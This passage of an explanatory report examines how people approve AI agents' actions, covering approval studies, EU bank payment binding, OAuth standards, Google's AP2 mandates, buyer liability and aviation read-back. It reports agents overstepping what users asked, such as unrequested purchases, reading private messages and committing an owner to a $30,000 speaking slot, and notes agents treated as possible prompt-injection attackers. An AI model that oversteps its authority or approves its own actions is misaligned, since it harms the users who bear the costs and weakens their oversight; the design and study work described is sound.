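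Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Participants did not always follow even their clear preferences. Before the simulated day, they said how an assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action because of an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

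People with standing rules approved more of the same actions than the other groups did, which is harder to explain. Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt, leaving the prompts to people more willing to approve. But this can't account for the whole gap. "Never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, and if users had instead been prompted for all 31 and refused every one, the group's approval rate would still have been 58 percent, compared with 46 percent under automatic review.

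Perhaps people felt their rules already protected them, or saw each prompt as a sign that the assistant was obeying. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

Overreach is not always harmful. All 31 people with standing rules who were asked about the call to the airport approved it, as did 88 percent of those deciding case by case, and many of them were probably glad of the help. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32 percent for case-by-case approval, 40 percent for automatic review and 61 percent for standing rules, so the pattern remains. More troubling, 17 of 23 people with standing rules let the assistant read their private messages, although the messages were fictional and people might protect their own more carefully.

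In a real product, software would also have to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a model use the names and descriptions of 120 tools to sort them into types of action, then simulated a "never" rule for each type. The rules failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 percent. The participants' rules avoided this problem because a researcher had checked the type of every action beforehand.

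Narrower rules would probably work better. Yan suggests that software look for patterns in a user's answers and propose rules for her to confirm. If she repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, for example, it could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about everyone else. The settings page could also show examples of the prompts an "ask" rule would produce. For actions that can be reversed, a short countdown could replace the question and give the user time to cancel, as delayed sending does for email.

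### Comparing the results with the coding agent

In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. In the standing-rules study, people deciding case by case stopped 60 percent of overreach. In the ledger study, volunteers with the least detailed screen refused 45 percent of unsafe requests.

The proportion of bad actions may explain part of the gap. The coding testers saw one dangerous command among routine prompts, whereas the other participants answered at most 18 prompts, and between a third and a half of the actions should have been stopped. Frequent bad requests may have kept those participants alert. But the ledger volunteers saw the highest proportion and still did worse than the people supervising the simulated day, probably because the barest screen didn't show the facts they needed. Shell commands are also harder to judge than a request like "Buy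 a $25 airport lounge pass", which anyone can understand, because they require technical knowledge and sometimes knowledge of the project.

Another difference is that Anthropic's classifier made the decision itself, whereas the model in the standing-rules study only referred actions to people. It referred all seven cases of overreach, and people then approved almost half of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

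Blocking makes sense for a command that would wipe a live database, because hardly any user wants that. The model can detect that the user didn't request the lounge pass, but only the user knows whether she would like it now that the assistant has suggested it.

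## Bank payments: approval tied to one amount and one payee

European banks have had to bind each approval to a particular payment since September 2019. The rule comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets out how banks and other payment companies must check that a customer really ordered an online payment. It doesn't mention AI agents, but designers of agents can copy the way it combines step-up authentication with binding.

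### What the rule requires

The regulation is based on *strong customer authentication*, which requires the customer to prove her identity in at least two of three ways: with something she knows, such as a PIN, something she has, such as her phone, or a physical trait, such as her fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. The bank has to block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five failures in a row.

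For online payments, Article 5 adds *dynamic linking*:

- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to the amount and payee she agreed to.
- Before accepting the code, the bank must check that it corresponds to that amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must make the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage. The regulation doesn't prescribe a particular technology. According to the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code, and the bank can link the code to the payment at any stage before the payer's final authorisation.

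### One transfer and one changed digit

Suppose the tenant from the first section has an account in the EU and owes 2,400 euros. Her agent submits the transfer, and the bank's app shows her the amount and "Hartwell Property Management, account ending 4471". She approves it with her phone and her fingerprint. The bank now needs a code that fits only this payment. One option is a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key *K*:

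code = MAC(K, amount, payee's account, transaction number)

The bank computes the code again from the payment it is about to execute. If the two codes differ, it refuses the payment.

An attacker might change one digit of the landlord's account number after the tenant has approved the payment. A European account number (IBAN) contains two check digits that expose any single wrong digit, so the attacker would have to correct those too. The recomputed code would still be different, and the payment would stop. If the bank shortens its codes to six digits, an altered payment will match by chance about once in a million tries.

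Binding can't help if the account number was already wrong when the bank displayed the payment. The tenant would see the wrong account, approve it and receive a valid code for it. If the screen shows only the last four digits and the changed digit is in the middle of the number, she can't notice the error.

The rule covers the amount and the payee but not the date, so the code could remain valid if the agent moved the rent from 30 October to 30 November. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. Under that wording, the code would still match if the agent swapped the amounts of a 1,000-euro payment and a 3,000-euro payment within the batch. An agent's approval should cover every validated parameter, including the date and each amount.

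Batches are also difficult for the person approving them. One concern, submitted in a question to the European Banking Authority, was that a single file might contain thousands of account numbers. Software can compute one code for a file of any length, but a payroll clerk will not read them all before approving the file.

### Payments that need no fresh approval

Asking for two proofs of identity at every payment would cause approval fatigue, so the regulation lets banks skip strong authentication in several cases:

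- **Small online payments.** Each can be up to 30 euros, as long as the payments since the last strong authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five.
- **Contactless payments in shops.** The limits are 50 euros each, and 150 euros in total or five payments in a row.
- **Trusted payees.** The customer needs strong authentication to create or change the list, but not to pay someone on it.
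- **Recurring payments.** If the amount and payee stay the same, only setting up or changing the series and making the first payment require it.
- **Transfers between a customer's own accounts** at the same bank.

Banks can also exempt an online payment that their monitoring software rates as low-risk. The software must find no unusual spending, device or location and no sign of malware or a known fraud pattern. The size limit depends on how much fraud the bank has had in that type of payment, as a share of the money sent:

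| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, transfers | Highest fraud rate, cards |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.015% | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

A bank can exempt transfers of up to 500 euros only if it loses no more than 5 euros to fraud for every 100,000 euros its customers send. If its fraud rate exceeds that limit for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption for transfers in that range. A company that runs agents could likewise let an agent act without asking only while the agent's measured error rate stays low. The company would also have to count honest mistakes, which the banks' rate excludes because it covers only unauthorised and fraudulent payments.

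The tenant's rent is too large for the low-risk exemption, but the bank could exempt it if the landlord is on her list of trusted payees. That list works as a standing rule with no limit on the amount, so if her agent misread 2,400 as 24,000, the payment could go through without a new approval unless the bank's monitoring caught it. A recurring payment is safer because it also fixes the amount. Both are better protected than the "Always allow" buttons in many agent products because the customer must use strong authentication to set them up.

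### The replacement rules

The EU is replacing the payment services directive behind this regulation. According to PwC Legal, a new Payment Services Regulation and a third payment services directive, PSD3, will repeal it along with the separate directive on electronic money. Agence Europe reports in *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) that the member states' ambassadors approved the agreed package on 22 April 2026.

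Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), a law firm's briefing, expected formal adoption of the new rules by early summer. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so even on that timetable they would not apply until about spring 2028. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* estimates late 2027, which therefore looks too early. In late 2026, the 2018 regulation and its dynamic linking requirement still govern the tenant's transfer.

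After 27 months, banks will have to offer a free check for all credit transfers that compares the payee's name with the account. The bank could then warn the tenant that the altered account number on her screen doesn't belong to her landlord, which a code tied to that account can't reveal.

### How software requests one approval

Most agents reach other services through *OAuth*, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. The program receives an access token, a digital credential that it sends with each request. Several newer standards can add some of the protections that Article 5 provides for bank payments.

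RFC 9470, an internet standard from 2023, defines a protocol for step-up authentication. If the agent requests a large transfer with a token from this morning's login, the bank's server can reject the request and specify how strong and how recent the login must be. The agent's software then sends the tenant to log in again and resubmits the request with the new token.

RFC 9396, also from 2023, defines *rich authorization requests*. An ordinary OAuth request may cover something as broad as "make payments". A rich request has separate fields for the type of action, the amount and the payee's account, so the bank can show those values to the tenant and limit the token to them. Vuppala's article in Biometric Update gives the example of a request limited to viewing a single dashboard. He adds that the organisation, not the standard, has to decide what a user may delegate, and the receiving system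 has to enforce that decision.

CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) moves the approval to a second device. The agent's software asks the bank to contact the tenant, and the approval prompt appears on her phone. The request can include a *binding message*, a short text such as "RENT 58" that appears both on her phone and where she is using the agent, so she can tell that the prompt belongs to her request. Despite its name, this message isn't binding in the sense of Article 5, because it doesn't void the approval if the payment changes. For that, the request needs the detailed fields of RFC 9396.

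A passkey can prove that a person took part, because the device holding it signs the bank's challenge only after the tenant touches a sensor. This protection is lost if the agent can operate the software that holds the passkey. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov raised the problem, at a conference, of agents that can present a valid passkey when nobody has verified the specific intent behind the request. The article also reports that the US standards agency NIST has seen people share too many credentials with agents.

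| Mechanism | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up challenge (RFC 9470) | Someone logged in recently by a strong method | Which payment they meant to approve |
| Detailed request (RFC 9396) | Which action the permission covers | Whether anyone read it |
| Second device (CIBA) | Someone approved on the registered phone | Whether they compared the message |
| Passkey touch | Someone touched the device | Who it was, unless the device also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face |
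| Fingerprint match | The sample matches the registered person | Whether she understood the payment or acted freely |

A biometric match proves less than product descriptions may suggest. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, points out that someone could replay a recorded sample, so a system that wants proof of a living person needs a separate *liveness* check. A phone's front camera can also capture a face while the owner is doing something else, so NIST requires a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, before a face counts as an intention to log in. An intention to log in does not show that the owner approved a 2,400-euro payment.

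A passkey's signature doesn't cover the amount by default either. Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard, adds the amount to the signed data. The browser, not the shop's page, displays the payment details, and the bank checks that the signed details match the payment it expects. This protects against a shop that shows the customer one amount and sends the bank another.

### Expiry, single use and a second person

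The receiving system has to record each approval as used and reject it the next time, because tying an approval to one amount and one payee doesn't prevent it from being accepted twice. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposal to the body that publishes internet standards, also makes a refused request permanently unusable, so an agent can't keep resubmitting it until somebody gives in.

Expiry also gives a thief less time to exploit an unused approval. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action and warns against letting one approval cover later payments just because they happen in the same login session. A short limit works for the tenant because the bank can accept the payment as soon as she approves it, but it works badly when a second person must approve and is in a meeting.

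Some actions need a second person's approval because the requester should not be the one to decide. In Vuppala's example, an employee, Emily, asks an agent for access to a dashboard. She confirms what the agent will submit, but someone with authority over the dashboard must approve it. Before granting access, the software checks that the approver still has that authority and that Emily is still eligible. If she has moved to another team, the software pauses the request for review.

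Two approvals must refer to the same parameters and come from different people. The agent, or whoever started the request, must not count as one of them. If two people checked independently and each caught 13.6 percent of bad actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

If each person catches 60 percent of mistakes, as in the simulated day with case-by-case approval, two people checking independently would catch 84 percent. Real pairs will probably do worse, because a mistake that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the other, and each may rely on the other to read carefully.

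### Login requests that wore a user down

In September 2022 an intruder with a stolen password sent repeated login requests to an Uber contractor, who refused at first but eventually accepted one. Microsoft estimated that year that about 1 percent of users approve a simple, unexpected request on the first try. If the chance stayed at 1 percent each time, an attacker would need 69 requests for an even chance of success. But most people would probably never accept, and a tired or confused person might accept much sooner.

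Microsoft's answer was *number matching*, which it made compulsory in its login app in May 2023. The user has to type a number shown on the login screen into her phone. Someone who hasn't tried to log in has no number to type, and a random guess at two digits succeeds about once in 100 tries. Number matching should stop reflexive taps, but an attacker can still phone the user and read out the number. The 1 percent estimate covers only the older one-tap prompts, so it doesn't measure how much number matching reduced wrongful approvals.

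Typing the code is important because, if a prompt only asks the user whether the codes on two screens match, she can confirm without looking. Gervais reports that NIST no longer accepts this kind of prompt for that reason. CIBA's binding message has the same weakness if the tenant only has to tap "Approve".

Number matching is less useful against an agent's mistakes. It confirms that the request on the phone belongs to the session on the screen, but the two also match when the tenant's own agent has chosen the wrong payee. For a new payee, the bank could instead ask the tenant to type the last four digits of the account number from her lease. This would take some extra effort, but it would make her check the payment against something the agent didn't write.

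### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people had to sign any transfer from Bybit's wallet. The approval page showed them a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

The approval met every condition that a system usually checks: the right people signed, their signatures were genuine, and the signatures were bound to the transaction that ran. A fingerprint check would only have confirmed the signers' identities. Having several signers didn't help much because they relied on the same false display. If each person has almost no chance of catching a bad transaction on such a screen, adding more signers barely improves the chance that someone will.

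An exact summary must therefore appear on a trusted display, outside the control of the agent and of any web page an attacker might alter. Article 5 covers this by requiring banks to protect the displayed information as well as the code. When customers approve payments on a phone, the regulation also requires separate secure environments on the device and checks for altered software. These precautions matter more if an agent can operate the same phone.

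A trusted display also has to be readable. Some signing devices show the true transaction as a string of code, which is little help to someone who can't interpret it. When two people must approve a transaction, the second should use a different device and, ideally, different software to decode it, so that one compromised page can't deceive both.

### Proof that a person approved

Several companies and volunteers are now building these checks for agents. In September 2026 iProov published the *Human Approval and Presence Specification* (HAPS), an experimental set of rules for pausing an action, showing it to a person, obtaining proof that the person is present and approves, and verifying that proof before the action runs. The organisation using HAPS decides which actions need this process. HAPS doesn't specify how to prove presence, and its published sample code is incomplete.

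In October iProov launched a commercial service based on the specification. When a company's policy software holds an action, the service shows the exact action to a named approver, who completes a live face check. The service then issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. If the amount or destination changes, the credential no longer matches and the system blocks the payment. This is close to dynamic linking, but it covers any kind of action and uses a face check in place of the bank's two proofs.

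iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, argues that the check keeps agents from impersonating people because agents "will never have faces". But an attacker doesn't need a face to feed fake video into a camera, so the protection depends on how well the liveness check detects it. iProov sells such checks, and its two announcements report no test of whether approvers notice an altered payment.

Oracle also announced in October 2026 that its cloud identity service can use biometrics to verify the person who approves a sensitive action, such as releasing a payment or changing access permissions. The release includes a disclaimer that features and timing may change. Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* describes this as a plan and notes that verifying a person's identity doesn't authorise a particular action. Applications still have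 to connect the face check to the action. Oracle says its existing service asks employees to repeat the check periodically, for example at random every 7 to 14 days. This may reveal that someone has handed over an account, but it doesn't show that the employee approved a particular payment.

Other systems differ mainly in where the person sees the action:

- **At the bank.** Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions* describes a service that asks an account holder for a live selfie before the bank processes an agent's transaction. The screen shows the transaction first.
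- **Through the agent.** Proof, a company covered in Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, signs evidence that links a person's verified identity to the terms she approved. The agent presents the action for her review, so the design needs some safeguard against an agent that presents it wrongly.
- **On the user's laptop.** Tempo's *Human authorization in agentic workflows* describes a tool that requires a fingerprint touch for a specific software change or deployment, because malware could otherwise approve with credentials stored on the machine.
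- **On a separate device.** HARP's *Spec Overview*, which describes an open draft standard, objects that people now approve coding agents' actions inside programs that the agents control. It moves the approval to another device and ties it to a digital fingerprint of the exact plan, file change or command.

A separate device is probably the best of these for high-risk actions, as long as it builds its summary from the action itself and not from the agent's description. Thallapelly (2026) proposes a token that also binds the readable text the person saw. An investigator could then establish what the person agreed to, but the receiving system would still have to check that the text describes the action correctly.

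A company can test much of this before relying on it. Gervais suggests approving a valid request, then changing the destination, widening the permissions, or trying to use the approval twice or after it expires. The system should reject each attempt. Tsipursky would also test employees by having an agent quietly alter a term in a convincing purchase request and measuring whether they notice. Both tests are necessary because software can perfectly enforce an approval that a person gave by mistake.

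The tests should include the fallback for people who can't use the face check. NIST requires a non-biometric option for biometric login. If that option is a code emailed to an inbox the agent can read, the agent can approve its own payment.

Finally, the record should distinguish a payment a person has just approved from one that ran under an earlier permission. Gervais warns that systems may label both "human-approved". The tenant's first rent payment and the twelfth in a recurring series can both be legitimate, but she looked at only the first before the money moved. Shopping agents raise the same issue when they buy something within limits the user approved in advance.

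## Purchases by shopping agents: recorded limits and mistaken orders

A shopper who tells an agent to book a vacation for under 3,000 dollars has approved little more than a budget. The payments news site PYMNTS notes that the agent can still choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. The standing spending rule in Yan's experiment had the same weakness.

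Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, to make advance approvals precise enough for sellers and payment companies to check. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the shopper is away, such as buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which is developing it into a standard. AP2 is still at an early stage. The sample agents in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* use imitation payment providers, so people can try them without moving any money.

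### What the shopper signs at checkout

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. An agent must therefore present a *mandate*, a signed digital record of what it may do. The *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the seller. The *payment mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the one that holds the card details (such as a digital wallet).

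Suppose the tenant from the rent example wants a flight and stays with her agent until the purchase is complete:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the airline sends back a signed copy of the order.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that ordinary program code controls without a language model.
3. The screen shows her the order and the payment. She approves with her fingerprint, for example, and the software signs both mandates.
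4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The airline checks that the approved order matches its current one. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.
6. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a *hash* of the airline's order, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order. A mandate for a 900-dollar flight therefore can't be used to pay for a different flight at the same price. Dynamic linking wouldn't detect that swap because it covers only the amount and the payee.

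The signature may not be the shopper's own. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets the trusted surface sign with a credential she received from an outside issuer, such as her bank. It also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after she consents. If the provider signed and she later denies approving the purchase, the evidence against her comes from the company whose agent she is blaming. For an expensive order, her bank's app would be a more neutral place to sign.

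### What she signs in advance

When the shopper will be away, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks she wants to buy. After she confirms this and proves her identity, the trusted surface signs *open* mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. Once the agent finds something within those limits, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its own key. The open mandates identify this key, so a thief who copies them can't spend with them.

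The seller receives the open and closed checkout mandates, and the wallet receives the open and closed payment mandates. Their software compares the order and the payment with each limit and rejects the purchase if any check fails.

Version 0.2 defines limits on the seller, the items, the card, the amount, the date of payment and repeated use. The limit on items is strict. If the shopper approved one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks, the seller must reject an order for both the red and the blue pair, or for one pair of shoes without the socks. This limit works well for products the shopper has already picked out, because the mandate has to list the code of every acceptable product.

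None of these checks can reveal that the agent misunderstood the request, because the agent writes the limits itself and the fields AP2 defines include no copy of the shopper's own words. If the agent misheard "under 300" as "under 3,000", the seller and the wallet would enforce the wrong limit. The shopper can catch the error only when the agent repeats the task back to her, so the screen where it does this should quote her request beside the limits.

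An agent could also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids this unless the mandate's limits permit repeated use, but it relies largely on the agent's own software to follow this rule. The specification allows wallets and card networks to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. This gap is strange in a protocol that treats agents as attackers. Wallets should close it by recording each single-use mandate as used.

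### A trip for under 3,000 dollars

The tenant now asks for a trip to Lisbon from 12 to 19 November for under 3,000 dollars. Her agent finds a flight for 900 dollars nonrefundable or 1,300 dollars refundable, a hotel for 1,610 dollars, and travel insurance for 85 dollars. The cheapest combination, without insurance, costs 2,510 dollars, and the most expensive costs 2,995. Every combination is under the limit, so the agent can't use the limit to choose between them.

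| Choice | What AP2's limits can do |
|---|---|
| Total price | A maximum amount settles it, or a budget if there are several payments |
| Seller | A list of permitted sellers settles it |
| Day of payment | A date range settles it |
| Travel dates | Open, unless she approves particular flights and rooms by product code |
| Refundable or not | Open, unless the two fares have different codes and she approves only one |
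| Insurance | A list of items blocks it as an extra; a price limit alone lets it through |

AP2's date limit controls when the payment is made, though it is easy to mistake for a limit on the travel dates, which she stated clearly. A flight on 12 December would pass if the airline charged her in October. To restrict the travel dates, she would have to approve particular flights, and by then she would have done much of the shopping herself.

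An open mandate normally covers one purchase, but the flight and the hotel may be two purchases. If the user signs two payment mandates with a maximum of 3,000 dollars each, the agent can spend 6,000 dollars without exceeding either limit. A budget that covers both payments would prevent this. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so a developer has to enter 3,000 dollars as 300000. Its example of a budget appears to use whole dollars, so a developer who also entered 300000 there could authorise 300,000 dollars. The trusted surface should therefore calculate the amount it displays from the signed field.

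The seller can require the shopper to return and confirm, for instance when the request doesn't name a specific product. An airline could well do this when the request is just for "a trip". But the rule exists for sellers who are unsure whether they can meet the request, and a non-refundable fare gives an airline little reason to interrupt a sale.

The agent's own software should therefore send her a prompt before it accepts a term she can't reverse, adds something she didn't request, or changes the dates. The choice of fare shows why the agent can't simply pick the cheapest option. The refundable ticket is the better deal on average if the chance that she cancels is above

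1 − 900/1,300 ≈ 31%

Only she knows whether her employer might refuse the leave. A useful prompt would put the open choices together:

> Both fares fit your $3,000 limit. Flight to Lisbon, Nov 12–19: $900 with no refund, or $1,300 refundable. Hotel, 7 nights: $1,610. Travel insurance costs $85 and was not in your request. Choose a fare / Add insurance / Change / Cancel

AP2 also lets developers define new kinds of limit, such as "refundable fares only". Software that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet, so an airline that hasn't implemented this one would have to refuse the purchase or ask her to approve the order directly. This is the right default, but it means each new limit will cause extra prompts until most sellers support it.

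### Records of the buyer's intent and the seller's terms

Mastercard developed a similar scheme, *Verifiable Intent*, with Google. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes its aim as a shared record of the actions a user has approved, which every company involved in a payment could rely on. Mastercard has given it to the FIDO working group that also received AP2, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents the two schemes as parts of one foundation. The main difference is that AP2 sets out how a purchase proceeds and who checks what, while Verifiable Intent concentrates on the evidence that the companies share.

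This evidence may not currently reach the bank approving a payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that sellers, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a framework to give them access to this information.

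The *Legal Context Protocol* (LCP) records the seller's side of the bargain. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, launched it in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger and contributors including Google and IBM. American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains that payment protocols establish what someone paid, while LCP adds the terms, the governing law and the way to resolve a dispute. The association has an interest in a standard that specifies where agents take disputes, but the gap it identifies is real. In the Lisbon example, AP2 might prove that the tenant's agent bought a certain fare, but not which cancellation rules applied that day.

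The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) uses a small file at a fixed address on the seller's website. According to an early version of the protocol's site, the file links to the terms and can include a hash of them, so anyone can later check whether the seller has changed the wording. A flag in the file shows whether the buyer must expressly accept the terms.

PYMNTS reports that LCP halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The protocol's early website describes a weaker requirement, under which the agent itself can sign its acceptance of the terms for a high-value transaction. An agent's signature shows that software accepted the cancellation rules, but the tenant may never have seen them. A company that wants a person to decide would have to prevent its agent from signing alone.

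At the most basic level of the Legal Context Protocol, the agent finds the terms, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent, with no signature required. US courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely linked to when customers had no good reason to notice them. A seller could reply that an agent that downloaded the terms certainly noticed them. It is harder to say whether that counts as notice to the agent's owner. According to the protocol's *Appendix E*, the answer depends on the country, the parties and the terms.

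### When a buyer can undo a mistaken order

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, covers mistakes in online orders. Section 10 lets an individual cancel an order if she made an error while dealing with another party's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must tell the other party promptly once she learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it.

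If the tenant types 11 tickets when she means 1, and the airline's website charges her at once, she can probably undo the order under section 10. She has no such right if the site first showed "11 tickets, 9,900 dollars" with a button to change the number. The section therefore rewards sellers who provide a proper confirmation page. *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for testing whether agents meet legal duties to their users, calls this provision a "non-waivable floor", meaning that a seller can't remove it through its terms.

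The rule fits badly when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. If the agent books December instead of November, the tenant made no error in using the airline's system, because she never used it. A lawyer might argue that the agent is her tool, so its mistake is hers, just as a typing error would be. But the airline would answer that it sent the agent a complete order to check before payment, which gave it a chance to correct the date. The tenant would then have to argue that a human must get that chance. The section is unclear on this point, and the airline probably has the stronger argument.

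The result may be different if the agent belongs to the shop. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Amazon's assistant Rufus can track a price and complete the purchase when it drops to a set level. A customer who types the wrong quantity into a seller's assistant is dealing with the other party's automated system, the situation section 10 covers. The customer might therefore be able to reverse an error that could be final if made with an independent agent.

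In the European Union, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online sellers to give customers effective means to find and correct input errors before they order. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 also requires the order button to make the duty to pay unmistakable, with words such as "order with obligation to pay". If it doesn't, the contract does not bind the consumer. In April 2022, in a dispute over hotel rooms reserved through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button determine whether it meets this requirement. The button read "complete booking" in German, and the court left the German court to decide whether those words were clear enough.

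Both EU duties concern what the seller's website offers. An airline with a correction page and a properly labelled button has probably met both, even if only software read them. A badly labelled button might free the tenant from a mistaken booking, even though the defect is unrelated to her agent's error. When an agent orders through a direct software connection, there may be no button, but the seller must still ensure that the consumer expressly acknowledges the duty to pay. A closed mandate that she signed at checkout would be good evidence of that acknowledgement, while an open mandate is weaker evidence because she signed it before the order existed.

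European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, which would let them undo many of the mistaken orders agents make. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates. The law firm Linklaters lists the treatment of cooling-off periods and the rights to reverse a purchase among the open questions about agents' purchases.

If no special rule applies, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which seldom helps when only one side was mistaken and the other had no reason to know. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this law to contracts made by computer programs. After a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, automated programs traded at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority found that the programmer who wrote the profiting software hadn't known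 of the other side's mistake, and ruled that the exchange had broken its contract. The decision doesn't bind American or European courts, but an airline that sells an ordinary ticket at an ordinary price is in an even stronger position than the trader who profited in *Quoine*, since nothing about the sale looks wrong.

A seller's automated system can also cause the error. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. If an airline's chatbot wrongly told the tenant's agent that a fare was refundable, the tenant might make a similar claim, but her case would differ because the Air Canada passenger had read the chatbot's answer himself.

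### Who bears the loss

US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to 50 dollars. But use by someone who has the cardholder's authority doesn't count as unauthorised, and a shopper who gives an agent her card has given it some authority. She has a strong claim to the protection if a thief takes over the agent, but she probably has to pay if the agent buys a non-refundable fare within her spending limit. Cases between these are uncertain, such as when an agent spends 3,400 dollars after she allowed 3,000.

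Mandates could make such cases easier to decide. If the agent exceeded a signed limit, the record would show that the seller or the wallet accepted a payment it should have rejected, which gives the shopper a good argument for a refund. But if the agent stayed within the limit, the same record helps the seller prove that the shopper authorised the purchase, so a vague mandate can leave her worse off than no mandate. AP2 provides the evidence but leaves others to resolve disputes.

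PYMNTS reports that the retailer Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own. According to the CBS News article that also covers Rufus, American Express has announced that it will protect eligible customers who use certain agents from charges caused by an agent's error. This is more generous than the general rule, but the protection depends on what counts as an error. Booking the wrong month clearly does, while choosing a legal, affordable and non-refundable fare arguably does not.

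A payment limit also can't stop an agent from making a promise that its owner must pay for later. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an agent to get him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a request contains conflicting instructions. He also advised against using these systems for shopping for now. To prevent a case like Heyneman's, the confirmation requirement has to cover messages that accept an offer as well as card payments.

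In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other banks called for stronger safeguards for AI shopping agents. ConsumerAffairs, citing Reuters, reports that they worry agents may enter card details directly into websites or steer shoppers to payment methods with weaker protection. Customers also may not know whom to contact after a bad purchase. The banks want clear disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction. They have a stake in this because angry customers usually call their bank first, and the banks may bear some of the losses.

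ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to approve every purchase themselves where the settings allow it, and to pay by credit card. Reviewing a 3,000-dollar trip is worth a few minutes at the checkout, because it could prevent a flight booked for the wrong month. ConsumerAffairs also recommends saving the original instructions to the agent. This would be especially useful with AP2, because the tenant's sentence about Lisbon may be the only evidence that she asked for November.

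## Read-back by voice in air traffic control and hospitals

AP2 makes a shopping agent repeat its task before the shopper signs any limits, so that she can catch a misunderstanding. Pilots and nurses have used the same check, called *read-back*, for decades, repeating a spoken instruction so that the speaker can verify what they heard. The air traffic controller or doctor, like the shopper, knows what the instruction should be, and the pilot or nurse is in the agent's position. Researchers have counted the errors in both air traffic control and hospitals.

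### The loop between controller and pilot

1. The controller addresses one aircraft by its *call sign*, usually the airline and flight number, and gives an instruction such as "turn left heading one two zero".
2. The pilot repeats the instruction and adds the call sign.
3. The controller compares the two and corrects any difference at once. The pilot then reads back the corrected version.

Nordian, a publisher of pilot training material, adds that the read-back loop checks whether the controller said what he intended and whether only the right aircraft will act. But controllers often don't acknowledge a correct read-back, so the pilot can't tell whether silence means agreement or inattention.

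International rules specify what pilots must always read back. SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back*, an article in an online aviation safety library, lists:

- the route that the controller has cleared the aircraft to fly
- any instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross or backtrack on a runway (to backtrack is to taxi against the direction of traffic)
- the runway in use
- altimeter settings, which calibrate the instrument that shows altitude
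- the code that identifies the aircraft on radar
- altitude, heading and speed instructions
- the transition level, at which pilots change their altimeter setting

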